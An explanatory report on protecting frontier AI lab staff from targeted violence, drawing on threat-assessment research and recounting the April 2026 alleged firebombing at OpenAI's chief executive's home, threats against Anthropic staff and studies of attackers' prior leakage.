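# Protecting the staff of frontier AI labs from targeted violence and copycat attacks

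## Targeted violence, threat assessment and the staff of AI labs

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged a man who, they allege, threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive and then tried to set fire to the company's headquarters.

Guards, closed doors and files on hostile strangers can stop an attack on a lab's staff. These measures can also put critics who have done nothing wrong under surveillance, and make a powerful company harder to question or less attractive to join. How far a lab should go depends on how large the danger is, whom it threatens and whether the measures work.

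### Who is exposed

Anger at a whole industry can focus on a chief executive, whose name and face are public. Companies usually respond by giving their leaders executive protection, such as guards, secure travel and home security. People other than company leaders may also be in danger. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the man charged in April carried a document listing names and addresses that purported to belong to several AI chief executives and investors.

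Researchers who speak in public attract less predictable attention. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) describes a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and, on resigning in September 2026, accused both companies of recklessness in posts that went viral. Someone in that position can become widely known within days without ever having had a job that comes with a bodyguard.

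Receptionists and guards are in danger because of where they work. An attacker doesn't need to know who they are, because they stand between the entrance and the person the attacker came for. Families of staff with public roles are in danger because they live at the same address, though they have no public role themselves.

The Unabomber's campaign in the United States, the chief precedent for attacks on technologists, endangered people at universities, in computer shops and at home. Between 1978 and 1995 he sent or planted bombs in sixteen attacks that killed three people and injured 23, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested*. He repeatedly targeted computing. The chronology in the Los Angeles Times' *Signposts on a Lonely Journey* includes a Berkeley professor of electrical engineering and computer science, a man hurt in a Berkeley computer room, two attacks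 at computer shops, one of them fatal, and a Yale computer scientist injured in his office in 1993. Some of the injured were not the intended targets. A secretary at Vanderbilt University, for example, opened a package addressed to a professor. Three bombs hurt or killed people at home, and the Los Angeles Times' *Unabomber Sentenced to Life in Prison* reports a widow's account in court of finding her husband's body in their kitchen. The break in the case came when the attacker's brother noticed that the published manifesto resembled old family letters and went to the FBI. Because one man carried out all the attacks over seventeen years, the case is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen, but it does show the range of people they can hurt.

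### What counts as targeted violence

In targeted violence, the attacker chooses a particular person, group or place beforehand. Reddy (2001), in an article on school attacks from the US Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center, treats that prior choice as the defining element. CISA's *Pathway to Violence* (2025), a leaflet from the US agency for infrastructure security, adds that motive does not matter. A stranger who hates AI, a dismissed employee and a stalker who believes an executive loves him all fall under the term if they plan an attack.

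Much of the hostility to AI labs is not targeted violence. Protest is lawful and public, like the "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco in July 2026 pictured in Huo's article for NPR. Civil disobedience breaks a law openly and without violence, for instance by blocking an entrance, and calls for an ordinary police response, which may include arrest. Online abuse can do real harm and can be a crime, but most of it comes from people who will never act in person.

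Espionage is a separate problem from targeted violence, though the same department may have to deal with both. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that labs have recruited former intelligence staff to counter foreign spies. A spy wants code, documents or an insider's help, and benefits from going unnoticed. The two problems need different protections, since restricting access to files does not protect a receptionist from an attack, and a guard at the door does little about a bribed employee. A lab that treats both simply as "security" can end up using a firebombing to justify surveillance of its own staff.

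A peaceful protest can include someone who is dangerous. *Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995), a guide for American police, opens with 25 anti-abortion protesters outside a doctor's home in 1993, a few weeks after a gunman had killed another doctor. The woman leading the prayers called that killing a tragedy. A young man in the group told her that the killer was a hero, and she was worried enough to alert a police officer. Prosecutors alleged that the same man shot dead two people at two clinics in December 1994. The other protesters were no danger to anyone, and a security team that treats every protester as a suspect loses the help of people like the woman who alerted the police.

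### Threat assessment and threat management

Threat assessment means judging from someone's behaviour and circumstances whether they are moving towards an attack. Threat management means lowering that risk, through steps that range from a conversation or medical care to arrest. A person of interest is someone whose behaviour a security team follows over time, although the team has not shown that they have done anything wrong.

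Threat assessment starts from a distinction Fein and colleagues draw between making a threat and posing one. Many people who make threats have neither the will nor the means to carry them out, and some people who pose a threat never voice one. An office that only reads hostile mail will therefore spend time on people who pose no threat and miss some who do. Fein and colleagues focus on conduct, asking whether the person has shown interest in particular targets, followed or approached them, obtained or practised with weapons, or tried to harm themselves or anyone else. The assessor then asks whether the person is moving towards or away from an attack, and what could change that.

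Profiling starts with a type of person, defined by belief, diagnosis or background, and looks for people who fit. Research gives it little support. Corner, McEwan and Logan (2023), in *Grievance-fueled violence*, report no consistent demographic, ideological or psychological profile among lone attackers, and Brooks and Barry-Walsh (2022), in *Understanding the role of grievance and fixation in lone actor violence*, argue that sorting cases by ideology hides how the violence came about. *Modelling Drivers of Grievance-Fuelled Violence* describes an emerging consensus that ideology may be a flawed marker even of motive. Profiling by belief would be especially useless for AI labs, because fear of advanced AI is common among the people who build it.

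In practice, threat assessment and profiling overlap. The TRAP-18, a checklist for assessing possible terrorists, includes ideology and mental disorder among its eighteen items. It differs from a profile in the weight it gives to eight warning behaviours, which appear closer in time to an attack. One is fixation, an intense preoccupation with a person or cause that damages the rest of someone's life. Official lists of warning signs can also be very broad. The CISA leaflet lists reduced interest in hobbies, which alone would describe a large part of the population. The University of Minnesota's *Warning Behaviors/Indicators* cautions that no single behaviour means that someone will become violent, and that assessors should weigh the pattern and the whole situation.

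Managing a potential attacker can also go wrong. An investigator may use an interview to make clear that someone has noticed the person's behaviour and that it must stop, but the interview may also strengthen the person's interest in the target. Fein and colleagues give the example of a man who has only written one letter proposing marriage to a celebrity. He might lose interest if left alone, and a visit from an investigator might revive it. Prison keeps a person away from the target for a time, but Fein and colleagues think even a conviction does not guarantee the target's safety. They suggest that work, family or treatment may do more to turn a person's attention elsewhere.

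Some attackers will escape any such scheme. Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, studied the man who killed eleven people in Pittsburgh in 2018. He hid his planning, and the only message that announced his intention appeared about a minute before he started shooting. They concluded that assessment and physical security complement each other, since assessment makes wholly unforeseen attacks rarer and guards and doors are there for those that still happen.

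### The pathway to violence

Threat assessors usually use a six-step model called the pathway to violence to explain how a person gets from anger to an attack. ASIS International's *What is the Pathway to Violence?* credits the model to the researchers Frederick Calhoun and Steve Weston.

An illustrator loses most of his clients in a year. He blames an AI lab, particularly a research director he has seen in interviews. This is the *grievance*. Thousands of people might share it, and the lab would not be justified in doing anything about him beyond answering his letters.

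*Ideation* begins when a person decides that violence is a justified response. The Texas School Safety Center's *School Behavioral Threat Assessment Toolkit* points out that many people have passing thoughts of violence, so a passing thought is not enough. If the person tells a friend that he is going to hurt a lab's director, that friend becomes the most important person in the case. Assessors use the term "leakage" for telling a third party, or posting, that one intends to attack.

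In *research and planning*, he moves from reading about the company and its products to collecting information about the director herself and thinking about how an attack might go. *Preparation* follows when he acquires a weapon, and perhaps gives away things he cares about because he does not expect to come back. In *probing or breach*, he tests the security around her. He comes to a public lecture, tries to enter an area closed to visitors and leaves when a guard speaks to him. The last step is the *attack*.

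At each step, different people have a chance to intervene. Early on, the friend, a doctor or a debt adviser can step in. Once he has a weapon and has stated his intention, the police can. At the lecture, a guard can write down what happened and pass it to a colleague who has heard about the letters.

Versions of the model differ. The Texas toolkit has four steps and begins with ideation, while Gov1's *Learning The Pathways to Violence Can Prevent Violent Attacks* has all six and calls the fifth "probing and breaching". ASIS International warns that the path is not necessarily linear and that people can move along it quickly. Amman and colleagues want every new case to begin by asking whether the person is on the pathway, how far along they are, and how fast they are moving, though they add that research on speed is rare. The model describes people who completed the pathway, so a lab cannot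 use it to estimate how many aggrieved illustrators stop at the first step, though almost all of them surely do.

### Contagion and copycat attacks

After one attack, labs have to consider whether others will follow. Contagion is a rise in the chance of further attacks caused by an earlier one. A copycat attack is a single attack in which the attacker imitates or draws on a particular earlier one. Either can occur without the other being visible. For example, someone who would have attacked anyway may borrow an earlier attacker's method or slogans, which leaves the total number of attacks unchanged.

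Contagion and copycat attacks also differ in time scale. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015) fitted a model to American data and estimated that a mass killing with firearms raises the probability of another for 13 days on average. Amman and colleagues accordingly use "contagion" for an acute period of about two weeks, and "copycat" for imitation that lasts months or years and attaches to the attacker as well as the act. Other attackers were still invoking the Pittsburgh gunman in August 2025, almost seven years after his crime. Adding guards for a few weeks would be a sensible response to contagion but would not protect staff from a copycat who acts years later. The mass-killing data used by Towers and colleagues include only incidents with at least four deaths, so they do not cover a firebombing that kills nobody.

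### Tests of proportionality

A proportionate measure is suited to a real risk, no more intrusive or costly than it needs to be, and open to review as the risk changes. Fein and colleagues wrote for police officers, and a private company has fewer powers and weaker outside checks. Their advice on opening, recording and closing a case still carries over. With some thought for the people on the receiving end, it leads to five tests:

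- Is there conduct to respond to? A file on a person needs a fact behind it, such as an unwanted approach or a reported intention. The *2025 US Violent Extremist* (2025) indicators, a list for American investigators, include behaviour that may be lawful or constitutionally protected, and the list says that such behaviour should not be the sole basis for investigating anyone. For measures aimed at nobody in particular, such as a locked door, evidence of danger to the post or the place takes the fact's part.
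- Will the measure lower the risk? Moving the danger from an executive to a receptionist does not count as success. The Pittsburgh attacker had ruled out other targets that he judged too inaccessible or too well protected.
- Would something milder do as well? A reply to a letter comes before a visit, and a visit before a lawsuit.
- Who bears the cost? The person under watch does, but so may protesters, journalists, junior staff and a public that wants to know what the company is doing.
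- Who checks the decision, and when does it end? Fein and colleagues ask for written reasons at every stage, consultation with people outside the case, and formal closure once the person no longer causes appreciable concern.

The tests lead to different conclusions about the illustrator at different times. His angry letter about lost work is not conduct that points to violence, so it doesn't justify opening a file, but his friend's report justifies a careful inquiry because it describes such conduct. If he then finds work, lets the matter drop and gives no further cause for concern, keeping the file open for ten years "to be safe" fails the last test, even if the company had good reason to open it.

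### What each kind of evidence can show

Court records are the best source for when a particular attack happened, how it unfolded and who was hurt. A criminal complaint contains only allegations, but a guilty plea settles many of the facts. The Unabomber pleaded guilty to five bombings and acknowledged eleven more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Unrepentant Unabomber Gets 4 Life Sentences*. Neither complaints nor pleas cover people who considered an attack and dropped the idea.

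Studies of past attackers can find patterns across cases, but they rely on hindsight. Amman and colleagues found 13 of the 18 TRAP-18 indicators in the Pittsburgh case, but acknowledge that such a study includes evidence that came to light only afterwards. Tests of assessment tools have to account for the base rate, which is how common an event is in the population under study. Where attacks are very rare, even a good tool can have a low positive predictive value, which is the share of people flagged as dangerous who really are. *Threats to public figures and association with approach* (James, Farnham and colleagues, 2022) explains that violence against public figures is so rare that researchers often study unwanted approaches instead. Most attacks require an approach, but many people who approach uninvited mean no harm.

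*When severe violence becomes a script* distinguishes two kinds of evidence on imitation. Population statistics test whether the rate of attacks rises, while case studies test whether one offender influenced another. Finding no rise in the rate does not refute a clear link between two offenders. Opinion surveys measure what people fear or say they would excuse, but the people who would act are too few for a survey to find. Guards and other protective measures are hard to evaluate because a year without attacks may mean that they worked or that nobody was planning an attack.

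The experience of judges, politicians and others in threatened professions can show whether people speak less or leave their jobs when threatened, though an AI researcher may find it easier to leave than a judge would. Records of how labs monitor outsiders are the scarcest evidence. They tend to become public through a lawsuit or a leak, so they can prove that a company watched someone, but a lack of records doesn't show that a company that hasn't been sued isn't monitoring anyone.

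## Case records of attacks and threats against AI labs

Since the start of 2025, the public record contains one alleged physical attack on a frontier AI lab and its chief executive, the firebombing of April 2026. It also includes several threats, an alarm that was not followed by an attack, gunfire that may have been unrelated to AI, and a shooting at the home of a city councillor who had backed a data centre. The firebombing is the best documented because prosecutors filed a sworn complaint and the prosecution and defence have argued the case in court. The other cases are known from police records and press reports, and in some it is unclear whether anyone meant harm.

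Several episodes that alarmed people in the industry do not belong in the series of attacks and threats against AI labs. Police have arrested members of Stop AI, an activist group that wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, an act of civil disobedience. In November 2025 the San Francisco Public Defender's Office served OpenAI's chief executive with a subpoena for the trial of some of those members while he was on stage at a public event. Serving a subpoena is an ordinary legal act, though a guard could have mistaken the person delivering it for an attacker. Vandals also damaged Tesla cars and dealerships in 2025 because they were angry about Elon Musk's work for the Trump administration. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer in international relations at the University of Bath, connects that vandalism with the violence of 2026 in Dawn's *Resentment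 around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026), but counting it would add people to the series who had no quarrel with AI.

### Two cases from 2025

In 2025 police in Florida shot and killed a man whose delusion about a chatbot had led him to threaten OpenAI's leaders. He had grown attached to a persona he talked to through ChatGPT and came to believe that the company had killed it, The New York Times reported that June. His family could see the crisis long before security guards across the country in San Francisco could have.

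The second case began inside Stop AI, a protest group. One of its leaders said that a co-founder punched him in late 2025 in a dispute about the organisation. Stop AI expelled the co-founder, who disappeared a few days later. Its members feared he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police, and OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown. No attack followed, and the co-founder was still missing in July 2026.

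These events don't prove that he intended an attack, but the warning deserved a response because it came from people who knew him, had seen his behaviour change and had no wish to do OpenAI a favour. Like the woman at the 1993 protest who alerted the police, they might have hesitated to call if OpenAI had treated their whole group as an enemy. A lockdown is disruptive, but it puts nobody under surveillance, and a company can end it as soon as the danger looks smaller.

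### The firebombing of 10 April 2026

According to *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), which an FBI agent swore three days after the attack, a 20-year-old man travelled from Texas to San Francisco and, at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, threw a lit incendiary device at the home of OpenAI's chief executive. It started a fire on top of a driveway gate, and the man fled. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document on him.

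Neither incident injured anyone, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Police circulated a description of the man after the fire, and the officers who went to the headquarters recognised him from it (Shapiro, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire*, ABC News, 2026).

The document had three parts. Villalobos alleges that in it the man wrote that he had killed or tried to kill the chief executive, discussed the danger that AI poses to humanity, and set out the list of AI company leaders and investors. He also appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college on the day of the attack. The U.S. Department of Justice says he asked others to join him. His arrest did not remove all the danger to the people on the list, since anyone who had received the document could have acted on it.

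Hours after the fire, the chief executive published a photograph of his husband and their small child. He wrote that he normally kept his family private but hoped the picture would dissuade the next person from attacking the house. He also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified.

Villalobos states that the complaint includes only the facts needed to show probable cause, which is the standard for an arrest warrant and far lower than the standard for a conviction. Investigators may know more than the complaint includes.

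### The alleged steps towards the attack

The man's alleged conduct fits the six steps of the pathway to violence fairly closely. The *grievance* step is the best documented. He had joined the chat forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, about two years before the attack. From January 2026 he published essays expressing fear that AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026). Many people publicly express the same fear, so nothing at this step distinguished him from a peaceful campaigner. His lawyer told reporters that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures (Newsday, 2026).

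The first sign that the man was thinking about violence comes from Stop AI. One of the group's co-founders told Dawn that he had asked on its chat server whether he could discuss violence against AI founders. Moderators replied that such posts would get him banned, and he never came back. PauseAI counted about 34 messages from him, none of which explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as ambiguous. The Next Web reports that a PauseAI moderator had warned him that advocating violence was grounds for removal.

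These exchanges fall short of leakage, because he did not tell anyone that he intended to attack. He may have asked whether the subject was allowed because he wanted to argue about ethics. Still, the question justified a follow-up, and the moderators' answer closed off the chance of one. A rule against violent talk protects the other members and the group's reputation, but it also sends the person who most needs a conversation elsewhere, where nobody may be paying attention. A moderator could have enforced the rule and still asked him privately what he meant. Both groups have a strong interest in showing that they kept their distance from him, so their accounts are worth checking against the full chat logs.

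The main evidence of *research and planning* is the list of names and addresses, along with a prosecutor's claim at a May bail hearing that the suspect had planned for weeks, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. The prosecution says his *preparation* consisted of renting a car, obtaining a gun, ammunition and kerosene, and driving to California. Villalobos alleges no earlier visit to the home or the headquarters, so *probing or breach* is either missing or merged with the *attack* itself, when he struck the headquarters doors.

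If the dates are right, the fire came about three months after his first known essays, and the planning took weeks. But much of this account comes from prosecutors, who need to prove that he intended to kill, and planning is their best evidence of that. The defence might order or interpret the same events differently. The case therefore supports the model less strongly than it appears to.

### The federal and state prosecutions

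Federal and state prosecutors have charged the man with different crimes. The two federal charges are attempted damage to property by means of fire or explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The firearm charge refers to the firebomb, because the federal statute counts incendiary devices as firearms.

San Francisco's district attorney filed eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder. She alleges that the defendant tried to kill the chief executive and a security guard at the home. The Associated Press reported that the state charges carry a sentence of 19 years to life.

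The two sides disagree most sharply about whether he tried to kill anyone. A public defender called the case "a property crime at best" and said prosecutors had overcharged it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). At the bail hearing, the prosecutor answered that it was luck that nobody died and that he wanted to kill the people in the house, either with the fire or as they fled. The document and his alleged words at the headquarters support her claim. The physical evidence is less clear. The fire burned the top of an outer gate, and Villalobos lists no gun among the things officers took from him. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a housekeeper found a firearm two days later in a hotel room registered to him. If that was the gun he had brought from Texas, he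 apparently left it behind, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to shoot people as they came out.

The Associated Press quoted the US attorney as saying that the authorities would treat the attack as domestic terrorism. In the Justice Department's release, that statement applies only if the evidence shows that the defendant acted to change public policy or to coerce officials. Neither of the two federal charges is a terrorism charge.

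The state case had gone further than the federal one by the summer. The defendant first appeared in state court on 14 April and pleaded not guilty on 5 May. On 12 May a judge ordered him held until trial, finding clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public. The judge cited the violence and the length of the preparation, but also remarked that the defendant had thrown the firebomb incompetently. The defence had asked for release or bail of $10,000, pointing out that he had strong family support and no criminal record. One of his lawyers also asked whether the court would treat the case the same way if the alleged victim were an ordinary member of the public. The prosecutor called the suggestion of special treatment offensive and untrue.

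He first appeared before a federal magistrate judge in the weeks before his state plea, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. His federal defender did not ask for his release because the state was already holding him, but reserved the right to ask later. The magistrate set a preliminary hearing for 12 May. The federal and state charges were both still pending on 8 July, when the state judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides only whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial.

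### The mental health evidence

The defence has said from the start that the man was in an acute mental health crisis. The district attorney at first rejected this, saying there was no evidence of mental health problems and that he had understood what he believed to be his mission.

Evidence since then has favoured the defence, although it is incomplete. At the state plea hearing, the judge granted a request for a mental health evaluation. At the bail hearing, a public defender said the defendant had sought treatment for problems including psychosis, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had received more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of the doctor's report it provided. The defence replied that it had supplied what it meant to use and did not have to provide more until 30 days before trial. The judge accepted that the defendant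 might be seriously mentally ill but detained him to protect the public.

By July the court had heard that he had a diagnosis qualifying him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), his lawyer said that he had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. Maxwell reported in June that the defense was seeking diversion, but in July the public defender told reporters that they were not pursuing it for the time being.

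A qualifying diagnosis does not establish that illness caused the attack. The alleged planning does not rule out psychosis either, because someone with a delusional belief can still rent a car, book a hotel and keep to a schedule. For a lab's security team, the important detail is the date in February. If the defence is right, a doctor had been seeing him since then, for about two months before the attack. Around that period, moderators in two activist groups saw messages that worried them. None of these people had all of this information, and the doctor would normally have owed him confidentiality. The prosecution argued from the same facts that whatever support he had from family and community had not stopped him.

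### The search for an accomplice

In June 2026 the San Francisco Chronicle obtained records showing that police were looking for a possible accomplice. According to Maxwell's summary of the records on the local news site SFist, the suspect checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April. On 8 April a young woman whom police had not identified phoned to request a late checkout for him. He spent that night in Redding, in northern California, and returned to the hotel on 9 April, the day before the attack. The authorities have not explained the trip.

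The request for a late checkout is weak evidence of a conspiracy, because the woman who called could have been a friend, a relative or someone he had just met who knew nothing about his plans. Police had good reason to look for her. If she was an accomplice, he did not act alone, and she might still be a danger to the people on the list. But until police identify her and establish what she knew, labs should give the call no weight when assessing whether organised groups are planning attacks.

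### Shots at two homes

Four days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of a city councillor in Indianapolis who had supported the construction of a data centre. Dawn reported that the attackers left a note opposing data centres. Its report, which appeared more than three weeks later, identifies no suspect. The note makes the motive clearer than in most of these cases, though it could be misleading, and only an arrest would show who wrote it. The councillor did not work for an AI company, so the people at risk from hostility to AI include some whom no lab's security department protects.

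The evidence of targeting is much weaker for the shots of 12 April. Early that Sunday, two days after the firebombing, officers went to the chief executive's neighbourhood after a report of possible gunfire. San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) describes a car carrying two people that passed a residence at about the time of the possible shooting. Police arrested two people aged 25 and 23, seized three firearms and booked both for negligent discharge. The release does not mention the chief executive or any other target.

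Press accounts of the incident differ. Shapiro reported that the gunfire hit the chief executive's home and that it was unclear whether the two had deliberately targeted it. The Next Web repeated a local report that the car stopped outside and the passenger appeared to fire one round. It also quoted OpenAI's spokesperson as saying that the incident was unrelated to the chief executive and that nothing indicated anyone had targeted his home.

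The booking was for negligent discharge, which covers reckless shooting. Police did not cite California's separate, more serious offence of shooting at an inhabited house, though the district attorney decides what to charge. The denial in OpenAI's statement also carries some weight, because the company had just been attacked and had every reason to be suspicious. Together, these make coincidence the better reading, and a headline is not enough to count the incident as a second attack on the chief executive.

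### Threats against Anthropic and its staff

On 15 April, five days after the firebombing, a man entered Anthropic's lobby in San Francisco without authorisation. He showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it and said the executive was going to be killed and that he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported it in The Wall Street Journal, using records of the incident, in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*.

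The Journal's reporters treat the episode as a threat, but the man's reported words are those of a warning. He might have heard something real, been frightened by the week's news, been unwell, or been threatening the executive indirectly. Fein and colleagues' distinction between making a threat and posing one is useful here because it shifts attention to his conduct. He had come in person and had a particular executive in mind, which is enough to justify finding out who he was and what he knew, but not to call him an attacker. A guard who had simply thrown him out might have lost information about a real plot.

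In the same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat of extreme violence against employees' children. He described the violence as punishment for a theft he accused the company of committing. Neither the children nor most of their parents had any public role. The threat was serious for the families whether or not he could have carried it out, and it is the clearest case in the series of a danger that executive protection would not reduce.

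Ellis and colleagues also found records of San Francisco police responding to several other threats against Anthropic and OpenAI employees. Threats against AI executives rose sevenfold in 2026, according to *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026, in Fortune). An increase of that size is probably real, given how much more famous the companies became during the year. But the count may also have risen because security teams looked harder and employees reported messages they would once have deleted, both of which are likely after a firebombing. The rise in threats also doesn't show that attacks increased by the same factor.

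### The grievances compared

The people in these cases were angry about different things, and the evidence for their motives varies in quality.

| Date | Event | Reported grievance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Threats against OpenAI's leaders by a man in Florida | Belief that the company had killed a chatbot persona he was attached to | Press account of his delusion |
| November 2025 | Feared attack on OpenAI's offices | Opposition to advanced AI, combined with a quarrel inside Stop AI | Account of the group that raised the alarm |
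| 6 April 2026 | Shots at an Indianapolis councillor's home | A data centre project | Note left by the attackers |
| 10 April 2026 | Firebomb at a home and attempted break-in at OpenAI | Fear of human extinction | His alleged document and earlier essays; the defence points to psychosis |
| 12 April 2026 | Shots near the same home | None known | Police release names no target |
| 15 April 2026 | Man in Anthropic's lobby | Unclear | His reported words to a guard |
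| April 2026 | Threat against Anthropic employees' children | An alleged theft by the company | The threat itself |

In the most serious case, the man's stated grievance was fear of human extinction, and critics have cited this in a dispute over whether warnings about AI risk encourage violence. One case cannot settle that dispute. The man may have been psychotic, and a psychotic person can build a delusion from whatever ideas are available, as the man in Florida did from a chatbot. The Indianapolis shooting came from a quarrel over land and construction in which fear of extinction had no obvious part.

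None of the seven cases in the series has job loss as its known motive, although unemployment is prominent in the wider hostility that Fortune (2026) describes, alongside lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots and worries about dependence on AI tools. But only five of the cases have a reported grievance. If one in five such cases arose from anger about jobs, the chance that none of the five would is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The absence of a displaced worker is therefore no reason to think that displaced workers are harmless, and even less reason to think that people who fear extinction are especially dangerous.

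The differences between the grievances matter more for who might notice a problem. Other activists noticed the trouble in the two cases involving Stop AI. The family is likely to be the first to notice a chatbot delusion, though the company might also see it in the conversations, and Anthropic has reported one user to the police. Hostility to a data centre will be visible mainly to local officials and neighbours. A lab that watches only AI-risk activists, because of what the suspect in the firebombing believed, would miss most of the other people in the table.

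### The limits of a short series

The series cannot show how often attacks happen. If the firebombing was the only physical attack on a lab or its leaders in 2025 and 2026, and attacks occur independently at a steady average rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate is about 0.025 to 5.6 attacks in two years. That ranges from one attack in roughly eighty years to nearly three a year. Both the steady rate and the independence are doubtful, since hostility to AI has been growing and one attack may make another more likely.

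These case records are not enough to describe a typical attacker. The defence portrays the suspect in the firebombing as a normal 20-year-old who attended community college and worked at a pizzeria until his mental health declined. A security team that looked for young men like him would be basing its profile on one person, who had not been convicted when the judge set the August hearing.

The clustering of cases in April 2026 does not show that the firebombing set off the others. Some of the clustering comes from increased attention. The lobby incident became widely known only in July, when journalists obtained the records, and a similar visit to a lab in April 2025 might have left only a line in a guard's log. The Indianapolis shooting came before the firebombing, so it cannot have been a copy of it. That shooting is also unlikely to have prompted the firebombing, because the suspect was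 already at his San Francisco hotel that day and, if prosecutors are right, had been planning for weeks. Dawn reports no demonstrable ties between the attackers and no claim of allegiance to a shared organisation, although Lubrano objects to calling them lone wolves because they belong to the same sort of online world. Of these cases, only the alleged threat against employees' children and the lobby incident could have been influenced by the firebombing, and there is no public evidence that either was.

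## Studies of past attackers and how they came to attack

Because there are so few AI cases, security teams rely on research about people who attacked presidents, schools, workplaces and crowds. The researchers start from a known attack and work backwards, looking for what the attacker did, what he told people and what had gone wrong in his life.

### The samples

The U.S. Secret Service began the Exceptional Case Study Project after four incidents that alarmed it but never reached the news. According to KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011), the agency's leaders wanted to know more about how the people responsible behave. Robert Fein and a Secret Service agent, Bryan Vossekuil, looked for everyone who had attacked a prominent official or public figure in the United States since 1949, or had approached one in order to attack. They found 83 people and published their analysis in 1999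 as *Assassination in the United States*. The study's sample is the closest match for the danger to a lab's chief executive, because every target was a prominent individual.

Molly Amman and a colleague updated the project in 2016. The colleague's summary, *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015* (Ontic), describes 56 attacks by 58 attackers on 58 victims. Amman and the colleague used publicly available information and believe they found nearly every case.

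In a 2014 study, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert examined 119 terrorists who acted alone, including some who had only planned an attack. In a 2016 study, RUSI, a British defence think tank, analysed a database of European cases of lone-actor terrorism.

The two largest American government studies since then deal mainly with attacks on groups. The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examines 63 of the 160 "active shooter" incidents the FBI recorded between 2000 and 2013. These are shootings in public places that police or bystanders may be able to affect while they are happening. The study uses police files, which often contain interviews with relatives and colleagues. Two people coded each case separately on 104 variables, and a third read the file and settled disagreements with them. The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks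 in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 173 attacks between 2016 and 2020 in which at least three people were hurt or killed. In total, 180 attackers killed 513 people and injured 1,234. The report relies on press reports and on public court and police records, so it has less information about each attacker.

Neither government sample would include an attacker who throws a firebomb at a gate and hurts nobody, and the Secret Service's would also exclude someone who shoots one executive and leaves. The findings apply best to AI labs when several samples with different gaps agree on them.

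### What other people knew beforehand

The samples agree most clearly that somebody usually knew something. Each group of researchers counted something slightly different.

| People studied | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 119 lone-actor terrorists (Gill, Horgan and Deckert) | Family or friends knew that the person specifically intended to engage in terrorism | 64% |
| European lone-actor terrorists (RUSI) | The person had revealed extreme views or an intention to act | 46% |
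| 63 active shooters (Silver and colleagues) | The person had leaked an intent to commit violence | 56% |
| 180 mass attackers (U.S. Secret Service) | The person had threatened, directly or indirectly, to harm someone | 42% |

Differences in the records probably explain the gaps between these shares as much as differences among the attackers do. RUSI used a broad definition of leakage and still got one of the lower figures. Silver and colleagues also counted more than telling someone about a planned attack. They included boasts, fantasies and hints, such as a remark to a petrol station clerk about killing a family. About half of attackers seem to have let something slip, and fewer seem to have described a plan.

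Seven of the eight shooters under 18 leaked their intent, compared with 51 per cent of the adults. In RUSI's database, friends and family received 45 per cent of the leakage by religiously inspired attackers but only 18 per cent of the leakage by right-wing ones. A lab should therefore expect some attackers to confide in strangers online rather than in a parent who might call to warn it. In the Secret Service's sample, relatives saw worrying communications from 73 attackers, and more distant contacts, such as forum members, shelter staff and local officials, saw them from 71.

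Most people who noticed worrying behaviour did not call the police. In the FBI sample, someone spoke directly to the future shooter in 83 per cent of cases, and in 54 per cent at least one person who had noticed did nothing. Police heard about worrying behaviour in 41 per cent of cases, but no bystander reported leakage to the police. Silver and colleagues suggest that people fear overreacting or don't know what the police would do with the information. Relatives and friends may also hold back out of loyalty.

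Reporting a person does not always prevent an attack. In 2024 a teenager stabbed eleven children and two adults at a dance class in Southport, England, killing three girls. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, a review from December 2025, notes that he had been referred to government counter-extremism programmes three times. The Secret Service judged that 116 of the 180 attackers it studied had behaved in ways that called for an immediate response. In 39 of those cases nobody told a person who could act, which leaves 77 in which the attack happened even though somebody did.

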